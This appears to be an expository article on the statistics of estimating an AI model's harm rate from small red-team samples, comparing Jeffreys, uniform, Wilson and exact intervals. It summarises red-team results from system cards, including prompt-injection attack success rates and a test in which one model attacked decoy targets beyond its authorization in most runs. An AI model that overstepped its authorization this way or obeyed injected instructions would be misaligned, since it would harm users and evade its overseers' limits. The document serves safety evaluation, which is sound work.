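# Estimating a Model's Harm Rate from a Few Red-Team Trials: The Jeffreys Prior and Adversarial Test Selection

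## What a count of red-team failures is meant to estimate

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find inputs that make it produce harmful outputs. Testers write or generate prompts, run them, and count how many of the outputs are harmful. Developers and regulators often want to turn that count into a harm rate, meaning the probability that one interaction, drawn from a stated source, produces a harmful output. One standard way to estimate a proportion from a few yes-or-no observations uses the Jeffreys prior, a default starting assumption about the unknown rate. Statisticians recommend it because the resulting intervals are about as reliable as their stated level, so a 95% interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time. That property holds for independent trials from one fixed source, whereas red-teamers choose prompts because they expect them to cause failure.

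Suppose an evaluator runs 20 red-team trials on a new model and sees no harmful output, and the developer must now decide whether to release it. The model may still fail some trials of this kind. A model that fails 5% of them would show no failures in 20 trials 36% of the time, and one that fails 1% would do so 82% of the time. The developer also needs to know how the model will respond to prompts that users send, but the trials only used prompts that testers chose.

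### The test rate and the deployment rate

The variable x stands for an input to the model, such as a prompt, a conversation so far, or a web page that an AI agent reads. The harm function h(x) is the probability that the model's output on x counts as harmful. It is a probability because language models usually sample their outputs, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and dangerous instructions on the next.

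The function h depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a red-teaming study of personal AI agents, used two AI judges to score the same scenarios. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the harm rate was 46.0% with Anthropic's Opus 5 as the judge and 23.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Counting harm when either judge found it gave 50.0%, and requiring both to find it gave 19.6%. Each figure is an average of a different h, so a harm rate means little until the evaluator states who or what did the judging, and by what rule.

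The deployment distribution, D, is the mix of inputs the model will receive in use. The deployment harm rate is the average of h over that mix:

θ(D) = Σ D(x) h(x)

Here D(x) is the share of deployment inputs that are x, and the sum runs over all possible inputs. The test distribution, Q, is the mix of inputs from which the red-team trials come, and the test harm rate is the average of the same h over Q:

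θ(Q) = Σ Q(x) h(x)

θ(D) and θ(Q) differ only in their weights, but the weights can differ enormously. Suppose that one user input in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training), that 10% of these attempts succeed, and that the model causes no harm otherwise. Then θ(D) is 0.01%. If a red team sends only jailbreak attempts of the same kind, θ(Q) is 10%, a thousand times higher. θ(Q) can also be lower than θ(D), when users find a kind of failure that the testers never tried to cause.

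A count of red-team failures gives direct information only about θ(Q). Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a run of trials from Q with no harmful output places no upper limit on the deployment rate unless the evaluator adds an assumption that links Q to D. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI. They describe the usual test prompts as "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs" and separately define deployment prevalence as the share of real traffic in which the released model shows a given misbehaviour. They still want the distorted prompts, because these show how a model behaves in situations that ordinary traffic almost never contains.

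### From a count to an interval

For the test rate the statistics are fairly simple. Let n be the number of trials, k the number of harmful outputs, and θ the test harm rate. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability θ of producing harm, the count follows the binomial distribution:

P(k | θ) = C(n, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials are harmful. When k = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − θ)ⁿ. With θ = 0.05 and n = 20, this is 0.95²⁰, the 36% given above.

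Trials are independent if the result of one would not help someone who already knew θ predict the next. Whether they are independent depends on what counts as a trial, which may be a single response, a prompt or a whole campaign. Kaur describes an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each based on the last. That expert has run only one trial, and a second would require repeating the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and no shared state.

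The assumption of a common rate allows some prompts to be more dangerous than others. If testers draw each prompt at random from Q, then before the draw every trial has the same chance θ(Q) of producing harm, however much h varies from prompt to prompt. If they instead write 20 prompts themselves, the prompts are not a random sample, and Q is little more than a label for the kinds of prompts those testers tend to write.

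A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over θ that describes what the evaluator considers plausible before testing. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the binomial probability of the observed count and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over θ after testing. The arithmetic is easiest when the prior belongs to the Beta family. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ for θ between 0 and 1, and its mean is a/(a + b). Since the binomial formula has the same shape, multiplying the two just adds the exponents:

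Beta(a, b) before testing → Beta(a + k, b + n − k) after k harmful outputs in n trials

The numbers a and b therefore act like harmful and harmless trials that the evaluator has counted in advance.

A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Combined with 0 harmful outputs in 20 trials, it gives a Beta(1, 21) posterior with a mean of 1/22, or 4.5%. The middle 95% of this posterior, from 0.1% to 16.1%, is a 95% credible interval, meaning that θ lies inside it with probability 95%, given the statistical model and the prior. One harmful output in the 20 trials would have given Beta(2, 20), with a mean of 9.1% and an interval from 1.2% to 23.8%. With so few trials, the choice of prior also affects the estimate. The Jeffreys prior, which for a proportion is Beta(1/2, 1/2), gives a mean of 2.4% for 0 of 20, about half the mean under the uniform prior.

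Unlike a credible interval, a confidence interval needs no prior. If we repeated the test many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. This does not give the probability that any particular interval contains the true rate, although *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people commonly read it that way. The paper compares credible and confidence intervals by one criterion, coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the true rate when sampling is repeated with that rate fixed. A method is calibrated when its coverage stays close to the stated level.

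To calculate coverage in the 20-trial example, suppose the true test rate is 5% and many evaluators each run 20 trials and compute a 95% credible interval from the uniform prior. The interval includes 5% for evaluators who see zero, one or two harmful outputs, but starts above 5% for those who see three or more. The binomial formula gives a 92.5% chance of two or fewer harmful outputs, so coverage is 92.5%, slightly below the nominal 95%. Coverage would be different at another true rate.

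The formula that most introductory courses teach does much worse here. It gives the interval p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share of harmful outputs. With no harmful outputs, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals like this on a real benchmark of 20 questions about tool use. They recommend the Beta posterior or a confidence interval designed for proportions.

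### Why samples are small, and which model they should describe

A script can send thousands of prompts in an hour, so there is no good reason to stop at 20 if another model can grade the answers reliably. Expert time is harder to scale. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which specialists used the model to work on biological and rare-earth scenarios. Of 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. These are opinions about usefulness, not counts of harmful outputs, but they show roughly how large a sample a developer gets when one data point can take two working days of a specialist's time.

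Grading can cost more than the trials. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of a set of 510 legal contracts, which cost an estimated $2 million to have labelled by law students and experienced attorneys. Dividing the samples into categories makes them smaller still. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that took more than 60 mathematicians to write, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three. Red teams face the same problem when they need separate rates for, say, biological weapons, fraud and self-harm.

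Tests of AI agents can also have few runs per test. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage AI agents do while carrying out office tasks, reports 208 runs of the model mistral-24b, but these are split across 20 test cells, many with only 8 runs each. The agent caused damage in 12 of 16 runs on one task and in none of 8 runs on several others. For a task with no damage in 8 runs, the study's 95% interval for the damage rate still extends to 36.9%.

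Red teaming also changes the system it measures, because developers repair the failures they find. They may train the model further, add filters or change its instructions, and the old count then describes a system that they will not release. The release decision depends on the residual harm rate, which is the rate of harm in deployment with safety training, filters and fixes in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the effect of one such safeguard, a confirmation policy that sets out when an agent must ask the user before acting. In tests on workplace tasks, the policy cut the overall rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who assumed that the policy would halves the rate for the newer model, as it had for the earlier one, would have overestimated its effect.

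The same trained network can have different residual harm rates under different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A failure count from one configuration can't be used to estimate the other's harm rate, and every substantial fix requires a new sample that takes about as much work as the last.

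### What developers publish

To estimate a rate, a reader needs k and n in the same unit, and public documents have seldom given both. Kaur did a preliminary review of nine such documents, the latest from May 2025, including reports on GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama models. She found only one endpoint with an exact numerator and denominator for a binary harm rate, and no measure of how strongly the results of related trials were correlated.

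The one endpoint is evidently in Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2. The model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. From this, Kaur computes a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not include the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closest to what users experience.

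Cards from the second half of 2026 contain more of the information needed to estimate a harm rate. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives 95% intervals for the model's refusal rates on a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI also reports a test by Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, with 1,810 curated attacks that hide malicious instructions in content an agent reads. The estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

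Attack success rate normally means the share of red-team trials that produce a harmful output. In the Gray Swan test, each trial is a scenario with 15 attempts, and the attacker succeeds if any attempt works. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 8.5% per scenario would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, so a reader who mistook the per-scenario rate for a per-attempt rate could be wrong by a factor of 14.

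OpenAI built its hardest conversation tests around cases that existing models handled badly, and it warns in the card that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. It is similarly cautious about a rate of zero. In one test, it planted decoy targets around very difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI adds that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real use.

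In the executive summary of its September card, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but it does not give the number of attempts, which could be twenty or twenty thousand. A result for the earlier Claude Opus 5 is easier to use because it includes the number of scenarios tested. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the system card for that model reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario is one trial, the update rule turns a uniform prior into Beta(1, 130), which has a mean of 0.8%, for attacks like the ones in those scenarios.

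## How the Jeffreys prior works and how often its intervals are right

A uniform prior treats all harm rates as equally likely only in the unit chosen to measure them. In a test like Gray Swan's, the attacker has 15 attempts at each scenario. If every per-attempt rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, there is a 1% chance that the rate is below 1%. An evaluator could just as reasonably treat every per-scenario rate as equally likely. The chance that the per-attempt rate is below 1% would then be 14%, because a per-attempt rate of 1% corresponds to a per-scenario rate of 14% if the attempts are independent. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, trace the problem to the principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish and so, for a continuous quantity, gives results that depend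 on the scale.

In 1946 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for computing the prior from the statistical model of the data. The rule gives the same prior whichever scale the evaluator chooses.

### Deriving the prior

The rule uses the Fisher information, which measures how well the data can separate one rate from others close to it. For k harmful outputs in n trials, the logarithm of the binomial probability is

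log P(k | θ) = k log θ + (n − k) log(1 − θ) + constant

Statisticians call the slope of this function, as θ changes, the score:

score = k/θ − (n − k)/(1 − θ) = (k − nθ)/(θ(1 − θ))

The Fisher information is the variance of the score over repeated samples at a fixed θ. Since the count k has variance nθ(1 − θ), dividing by the square of θ(1 − θ) gives

I(θ) = n/(θ(1 − θ))

With 20 trials, the Fisher information is 80 when the harm rate is 50% and about 2,020 when it is 1%. Counts vary less from sample to sample when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, so the same 20 trials give a more precise estimate there.

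The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the information. The number of trials is a constant and drops out:

π(θ) ∝ √I(θ) ∝ θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

The Jeffreys prior for the harm rate is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. It has the same effect as adding half a harmful trial and half a harmless one to the observed counts. Its density rises towards 0 and 1, and it gives a 6.4% chance that the rate is below 1% and the same chance that it is above 99%.

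To see why the choice of scale makes no difference, let ψ be another measure of the same rate, such as the odds of harm. By the chain rule, the score for ψ is the score for θ multiplied by dθ/dψ. The information is a variance, so it changes by the square of that factor, and its square root changes by the factor itself:

√I(ψ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dψ|

Converting any probability density from θ to ψ means multiplying by the same factor, |dθ/dψ|. So an evaluator gets the same prior by applying Jeffreys's rule to the odds as by applying it to the rate and then converting.

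The Jeffreys prior is uniform on the scale where n trials are equally informative about every value. That scale is φ = arcsin √θ, for which dθ/dφ = 2√(θ(1 − θ)) and the information about φ is 4n at every rate.

The invariance applies only to a change of units within one experiment. An evaluator who records only whether each 15-attempt scenario succeeded has run a different experiment, and Jeffreys's rule then gives a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for the per-scenario rate. Under that prior, the per-attempt rate has a 24% chance of being below 1%, compared with 6.4% when the evaluator records every attempt. The rule for when to stop testing can also change the prior. This dependence on the experiment would be a problem if the prior were meant to be the one correct description of ignorance. Kass and Wasserman show that Jeffreys gradually gave up that idea and came to treat priors as conventions, like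 units of measurement.

### Four priors on the same 20 trials

After k harmful outputs in n trials, the Jeffreys posterior is Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2), with mean (k + 1/2)/(n + 1). For one harmful output in 20 trials, the mean is 1.5/21, or 7.1%, and the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 21.1%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) tabulate these limits for samples of up to 30 in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*.

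Statisticians have proposed other defaults from the same Beta family. Haldane's prior, Beta(0, 0), adds no trials, so the posterior mean equals the observed share. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, recommends Beta(1/3, 1/3). The table shows the results of all four priors for one harmful output in 20 trials, an observed share of 5%.

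| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Posterior probability that the rate is below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 9.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 28% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 7.1% | 0.5% to 21.1% | 43% |
| Kerman, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 6.5% | 0.4% to 20.0% | 49% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 5.0% | 0.1% to 17.6% | 62% |

Kerman's argument concerns the last column. The conventional priors pull the posterior towards the middle of the range or towards its ends, most strongly when few events are observed. Kerman calls Beta(1/3, 1/3) "neutral" because it leaves about half the posterior probability on each side of the observed share. By that standard, the Jeffreys prior slightly favours higher rates in this example, and the uniform prior favours them much more.

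Haldane's prior gives the evaluator no estimate at all when every red-team trial is harmless, because the prior density integrates to infinity and, in that case, so does the posterior. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2009), Jeffreys found both this prior and the uniform one "rather unsatisfactory" and preferred the prior from his own rule.

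With more data, the choice of prior soon stops mattering much. For 10 harmful outputs in 200 trials, the four posterior means all lie between 5.0% and 5.5%. The choice does matter with 20 trials, and Kass and Wasserman warn against trusting any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of quantities to estimate. An evaluator with only 20 trials needs some other reason to prefer one prior, and the usual reason for preferring the Jeffreys prior is coverage.

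### Why a Bayesian interval can have the right coverage

A 95% credible interval contains θ with 95% posterior probability, given the observed count. Its coverage is the fraction of repeated experiments, at one fixed θ, in which the interval contains θ. Bayes' rule does not guarantee that the two are equal, but in some problems they are, for example when θ is a location parameter and the prior is flat. θ is a location parameter when a measurement x equals θ plus an error whose distribution does not depend on θ. With a flat prior, the posterior for θ is that error distribution, reversed and shifted by x. The 95% interval then misses θ only when the error falls in the outer 5% of its distribution, which happens in 5% of repetitions.

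The spread of the count depends on the harm rate θ, so θ is not a location parameter. The transformed rate φ = arcsin(√θ) is close to one, because its estimate has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n) whatever the true rate. A flat prior for φ, which is the Jeffreys prior for θ, should therefore give roughly correct coverage.

Welch and Peers (1963), in *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general result. They start with an arbitrary smooth prior w(θ) and consider the posterior probability that lies below the true rate. Over repeated samples this number varies. If every one-sided credible limit has correct coverage, it must be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Welch and Peers convert it to a normal score z, which should then have mean 0 and variance 1. They find that, if we ignore terms of order 1/n and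 smaller, the variance is 1 and the mean is

(1/√n) × [ i′/(2i^(3/2)) − w′/(w√i) ]

Here i is the Fisher information from a single trial, and the primes mark derivatives with respect to θ. The mean is zero when w′/w = i′/(2i). Integrating gives log w = ½ log i plus a constant, so w is proportional to √i, which is the Jeffreys prior.

For a uniform prior, w′ is zero, and the formula gives a mean z of about −0.46 with 20 trials and a true rate of 5%. The posterior therefore tends to be almost half a standard deviation too high. This error shrinks as 1/√n, so any smooth prior has nearly correct coverage in a large enough sample. The Jeffreys prior removes the 1/√n term and leaves an error of order 1/n. *Objective Priors* (2011), a review of such results, calls it the unique first-order matching prior for a single unknown parameter.

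Welch and Peers could not in general remove the next term as well, because a prior can do so only if the skewness of the score is the same at every θ. For a harmful-or-harmless trial, the skewness is (1 − 2θ)/√(θ(1 − θ)), which varies from 0 at a harm rate of 50% to about 4.1 at 5%.

A bigger difficulty for counts is that the proof treats the data as if they could vary smoothly, but 20 trials can produce only 21 counts and so only 21 intervals. Coverage at a given rate is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain it. When the rate crosses the end of one of those intervals, coverage jumps by the probability of the corresponding count. With 20 trials, the Jeffreys interval for three harmful outputs starts at 4.4%. Coverage is about 94% just below that rate and about 99% just above it. Rousseau (2000), in *Coverage properties of one-sided intervals in the discrete case*, notes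 that for discrete data there is no established higher-order expansion of the coverage of one-sided posterior intervals unless the analyst adds some randomization.

Randomization here means adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count and computing the interval from the sum. This smooths out the jumps and gives perfect coverage, but two evaluators with identical results would report different intervals. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (Cousins, Hymes and Tucker, 2009) says that hardly anyone uses randomization outside theoretical discussions. The popular substitute is the mid-P method, which in effect always adds 1/2.

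The mid-P method modifies the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. For an observed count k, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count of k or more would. The mid-P method includes only half the probability of k itself. For one harmful output in 20, the exact interval runs from 0.1% to 24.9% and the mid-P interval from about 0.25% to 22.3%. The Jeffreys interval is slightly shorter still, from 0.5% to 21.1%.

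The limits of the exact interval, like those of the Jeffreys interval, are quantiles of Beta distributions. The exact interval uses Beta(k, n − k + 1) for the lower limit and Beta(k + 1, n − k) for the upper. The Jeffreys interval takes both limits from Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2), whose parameters are halfway between those of the other two, and it always lies inside the exact interval. Brown and colleagues use this to argue that the Jeffreys limits approximate the mid-P limits, which would justify the Jeffreys interval without a prior. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, points out a mistake in their algebra, which treats the inverse of a sum of two functions as the sum of their inverses. But Thulin reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the intervals' lengths. The exact interval is longer than the Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on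 average, almost regardless of the true rate or the confidence level, as one would expect if the Jeffreys interval were the exact one with a correction for discreteness.

### Coverage in small samples

Coverage at any particular n and θ is easy to calculate by adding up binomial probabilities. This is useful at n = 20, where theorems about large n don't establish the coverage. Brown and colleagues did the calculation for a range of methods, starting with the Wald interval, the formula taught in introductory courses. They found that its coverage was worse and more erratic than most statisticians had realized.

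In one of their examples, the true rate is 0.5%. As the number of trials grows, the coverage of the 95% Wald interval climbs to 94.5% at n = 591, then falls to 79.2% with one more trial. The drop occurs because the upper Wald limit for a test that finds exactly one event is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% at n = 591 and just below it at n = 592. About 15% of tests find exactly one event, and at n = 592 all of their intervals miss the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% by n = 953 and then drops to 85.2% at n = 954.

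Brown and colleagues show that the Wald interval can fall short of its stated coverage even when the expected numbers of events and non-events are both at least 5, or at least 10, which is the usual condition for using it. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, yet the 95% interval has a coverage of only 91.9%. With 17 trials at the same rate, coverage is higher, at 95.1%. Raising the confidence level does not help either. With 20 trials, the coverage of the 99% Wald interval is below 99% at every true rate and averages 88.3%.

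The main alternative outside Bayesian statistics is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It contains every rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from θ itself. The Wald formula calculates the standard error from the observed share instead. The next table shows the same binomial calculation for a test of 20 trials.

| Method | 95% interval for 1 harmful output in 20 | Coverage at a true rate of 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
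|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −4.6% to 14.6% | 63.9% | 87.6% | 92.1% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Uniform prior | 1.2% to 23.8% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5% to 21.1% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.1% to 24.9% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

At a true rate of 5%, the Wald interval misses in more than a third of tests, almost always because the test found no harmful output and the interval has zero width. The Jeffreys interval contains the true rate more often than the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals at 5%, but a good deal of this advantage is luck. All three intervals contain 5% when the test finds two or fewer harmful outputs. When it finds three, the Jeffreys interval starts at 4.4% and still contains 5%, while the other two start just above 5% and miss it. At a true rate of 4%, all three would have the same coverage,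 95.6%.

Because of these jumps, Brown and colleagues also compare averages over all true rates from 0% to 100%. The Jeffreys interval's average coverage is very close to 95% even for quite small samples, and if anything slightly better than the Wilson interval's. Their average lengths are almost the same. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either one. Above 40 they suggest the Agresti–Coull interval, because it performs about as well and is easier to teach. For 95% confidence, it adds roughly two events and two non-events to the data and then applies the Wald formula. In a comment published with the paper, Agresti and Coull say they would use the Wilson interval in practice and keep their own for elementary courses. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) support the comparison with theory in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*. Their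 expansions show that the coverage of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals fluctuates around the nominal level, while that of the Agresti–Coull interval is somewhat higher.

Cousins and colleagues, who are physicists, object to averaging coverage over true rates. A model under test has one fixed, unknown harm rate, and high coverage at other rates doesn't help the evaluator if coverage at that rate is poor. The average also depends on the scale used for the rates. If all rates between 0% and 100% count equally, half of the average comes from rates above 50% and only a twentieth from rates below 5%. Few evaluators would choose those weights for a safety-trained model. The coverage of the Jeffreys interval also drops sharply at rates close to zero, in a range so narrow that it barely affects the average.

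Cousins and colleagues prefer to average over data instead. In their physics problem, the number of trials, n, is random, so errors at different values of n partly cancel and the mid-P intervals have very good coverage. A red team that fixes n at 20 in advance doesn't benefit from this cancellation.

An evaluator may care only about how high the harm rate could be, so one-sided limits should be checked separately. A method can have good two-sided coverage because the errors at the two ends of its interval cancel out. The Wilson method is an example, and Thulin leaves its one-sided version out of his comparison because it performs so poorly. The one-sided Jeffreys bound does much better, which is consistent with Welch and Peers's result about one-sided limits.

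### The case for exact bounds

Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative." Its coverage never falls below 95% and is often well above it. With five trials or fewer, coverage is at least 97.5% at every true rate. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage cannot fall below the stated level, and examines how many extra trials this guarantee requires. To get a 95% interval with an expected width of five percentage points, an evaluator needs about 40 more trials with the exact method than with the Jeffreys prior. If the true rate is 5%, that means 329 trials instead of roughly 290. The extra trials add very little work when an automated attacker supplies them, but may be impractical when each one takes two days of an expert's time.

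Without the guarantee, an interval's coverage can fall below 95% at some true rates. Thulin calculates the lowest coverage of each method over true rates from 1% to 99%. At 250 trials the minimum is about 88% for the Jeffreys interval and 93% for the Wilson interval, and even at 2,000 trials neither has a minimum above 94%. Widening the Jeffreys interval until its minimum reaches 95% generally makes it perform worse than the exact interval. In one of Thulin's examples, with a true rate of 50% and a target width of four percentage points, the exact method needs 186 fewer trials than the widened Jeffreys interval. Shorter exact intervals exist, but they have odd properties. With one of them, the 90% interval may not lie inside the 95% interval.

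Thulin argues for exact methods partly because the binomial distribution is unusually trustworthy. Most statistical models only approximate the process that produced the data, so an exact guarantee means little, but a count of independent yes-or-no trials really is binomial. The argument is weaker in red teaming, where the trials often are not independent and the guarantee then no longer holds. The exact interval is still attractive for release decisions, because understating a harm rate is usually worse than overstating it. For one harmful output in 20, its upper limit is 24.9%, against 21.1% for the Jeffreys interval. A developer who can't tolerate the higher figure probably needs more trials whichever interval they use.

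### A simulation for language-model evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to study the same choice for language models. In the simplest simulation, each benchmark item is an independent trial with a common success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated this five times. For every dataset they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, using the Wald formula, the bootstrap (which resamples the observed data, here 10,000 times), the Wilson and exact methods, and a Bayesian posterior with a uniform prior.

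The Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate much less often than stated. Even with 100 items, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as stated at every sample size, including three items. The exact interval was wider than necessary.

The Bayesian interval had an advantage, however, because the experiment drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval used as its prior. The posterior is then the actual distribution of the true rate among datasets with a given count. A 95% credible interval therefore had to contain 95% of those rates, apart from simulation noise, whatever the count or sample size. A Jeffreys interval would have done equally well if the true rates had come from Beta(1/2, 1/2). The Wilson interval's result is better evidence because that method uses no prior.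 The Wald interval's failure is also better evidence, and it agrees with the exact calculations of Brown and colleagues.

Bowyer and colleagues vary the distribution of true rates in an appendix. The uniform distribution is reasonable for benchmark accuracy, which can fall almost anywhere between 0% and 100%, but much less suitable for harm rates. Claude 2 failed on 1.2% of held-out prompts in 2023, and only about one in 80 draws from a uniform distribution would be that low.

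## What the method says when no failures are seen

A safety-trained model may cause harm in far fewer than one interaction in a hundred, so small red-team tests often find no failures. The Jeffreys prior performs worst on these clean tests. The weakness appears even when the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as the interactions the evaluator cares about.

### The upper bound after a clean test

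An evaluator who has seen no failures mainly wants to know how high the harm rate could still be. A one-sided 95% upper bound is a single number, calculated by a method that should put it at or above the true rate in 95% of tests. The exact bound is the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3.0/n

The 3.0 is −log 0.05, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) lists some situations where people have needed it, such as a surgeon with a perfect record or an airline that has never had a fatal accident. The rule gives 15% for 20 clean trials, slightly above the exact 13.9%.

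The Jeffreys prior gives a much lower bound. After n clean trials the posterior density is proportional to θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(n − 1/2). Let λ = nθ, the number of failures one would expect in n trials. When n is large, (1 − θ)ⁿ is close to e^(−λ), and the density of λ is proportional to

λ^(−1/2) e^(−λ)

This is the distribution of Z²/2, where Z is a standard normal variable. Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with 95% probability, so λ is below 1.96²/2 = 1.92 with the same probability, and the bound on the harm rate is about 1.92/n. Under a uniform prior the factor λ^(−1/2) disappears, and the bound is about 3.0/n again.

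*Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) tabulates the bounds from several methods for small samples. The table below includes some of those figures and adds the uniform-prior bound and a larger test.

| Clean trials | Jeffreys prior | Mid-P | Uniform prior | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.8% | 25.0% | 28.3% | 31.2% |
| 20 | 9.1% | 10.9% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
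| 50 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0.64% | 0.76% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| Large n | 1.92/n | 2.30/n | 3.00/n | 3.00/n |

The choice of method changes the upper bounds for published results. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. If each scenario is an independent trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 1.5% with the Jeffreys prior and 2.3% with the exact method. In the study of AI agents doing office tasks, the 95% interval for a task with no damage in 8 runs extends to 36.9%, the exact two-sided limit. The Jeffreys limit would have been 26.2%.

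More data removes this disagreement when some trials fail, but not when none do. After n clean trials, the posterior mean under a Beta(a, b) prior is a/(a + b + n). The numerator comes entirely from the prior, so halving a roughly halves the estimate however long the test was. With no failures in 200 trials, the mean is 0.25% under the Jeffreys prior and 0.50% under the uniform one. This gap is small in absolute terms, but over a million conversations it means predicting 5,000 harmful ones instead of 2,500.

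### Coverage just above the bound

Suppose the true harm rate is slightly higher than the Jeffreys bound for a clean test. The bound is then too low whenever the test is clean. If at least one trial fails, the evaluator reports a higher bound, which does contain the true rate. Coverage is therefore the probability of at least one failure:

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−1.92) ≈ 85%

With 20 trials, the method's actual error rate is almost 15% for a model that fails just over 9.1% of the time, compared with a nominal rate of 5%.

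At higher true rates, clean tests become rarer and coverage recovers. It reaches 95% at a rate of about 3.0/n and 98% just below 3.91/n, the Jeffreys bound for one failure. Above that rate, a test with one failure also gives a bound that is too low. The probability of one failure or none is e^(−3.91) × (1 + 3.91), or about 10%, so coverage drops to about 90%. Just above the bound for two failures, about 5.54/n, the same calculation gives coverage of about 91%.

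The exact bound never has this problem, because its zero-failure value is defined as the harm rate at which a clean test has a 5% chance. The mid-P bound falls in between, with coverage of about 90% for harm rates just above its zero-failure value.

Suppose a developer will release a model only if the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is no higher than 1%. Because the Jeffreys upper bound is lower than the exact one, it meets this rule after about 190 trials with no failures, while the exact method needs 299. But a model with a true harm rate of 1% would pass the shorter test 15% of the time, compared with 5% for the longer one.

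Brown and colleagues say the two-sided interval's coverage drops sharply near 0% because of the same weakness, that its upper limit for zero failures is too small. With 20 trials, that limit is 11.7%, and coverage is about 89% when the true rate is just above it. Their modified Jeffreys interval replaces this limit with the exact two-sided limit, 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 16.8% for 20 trials.

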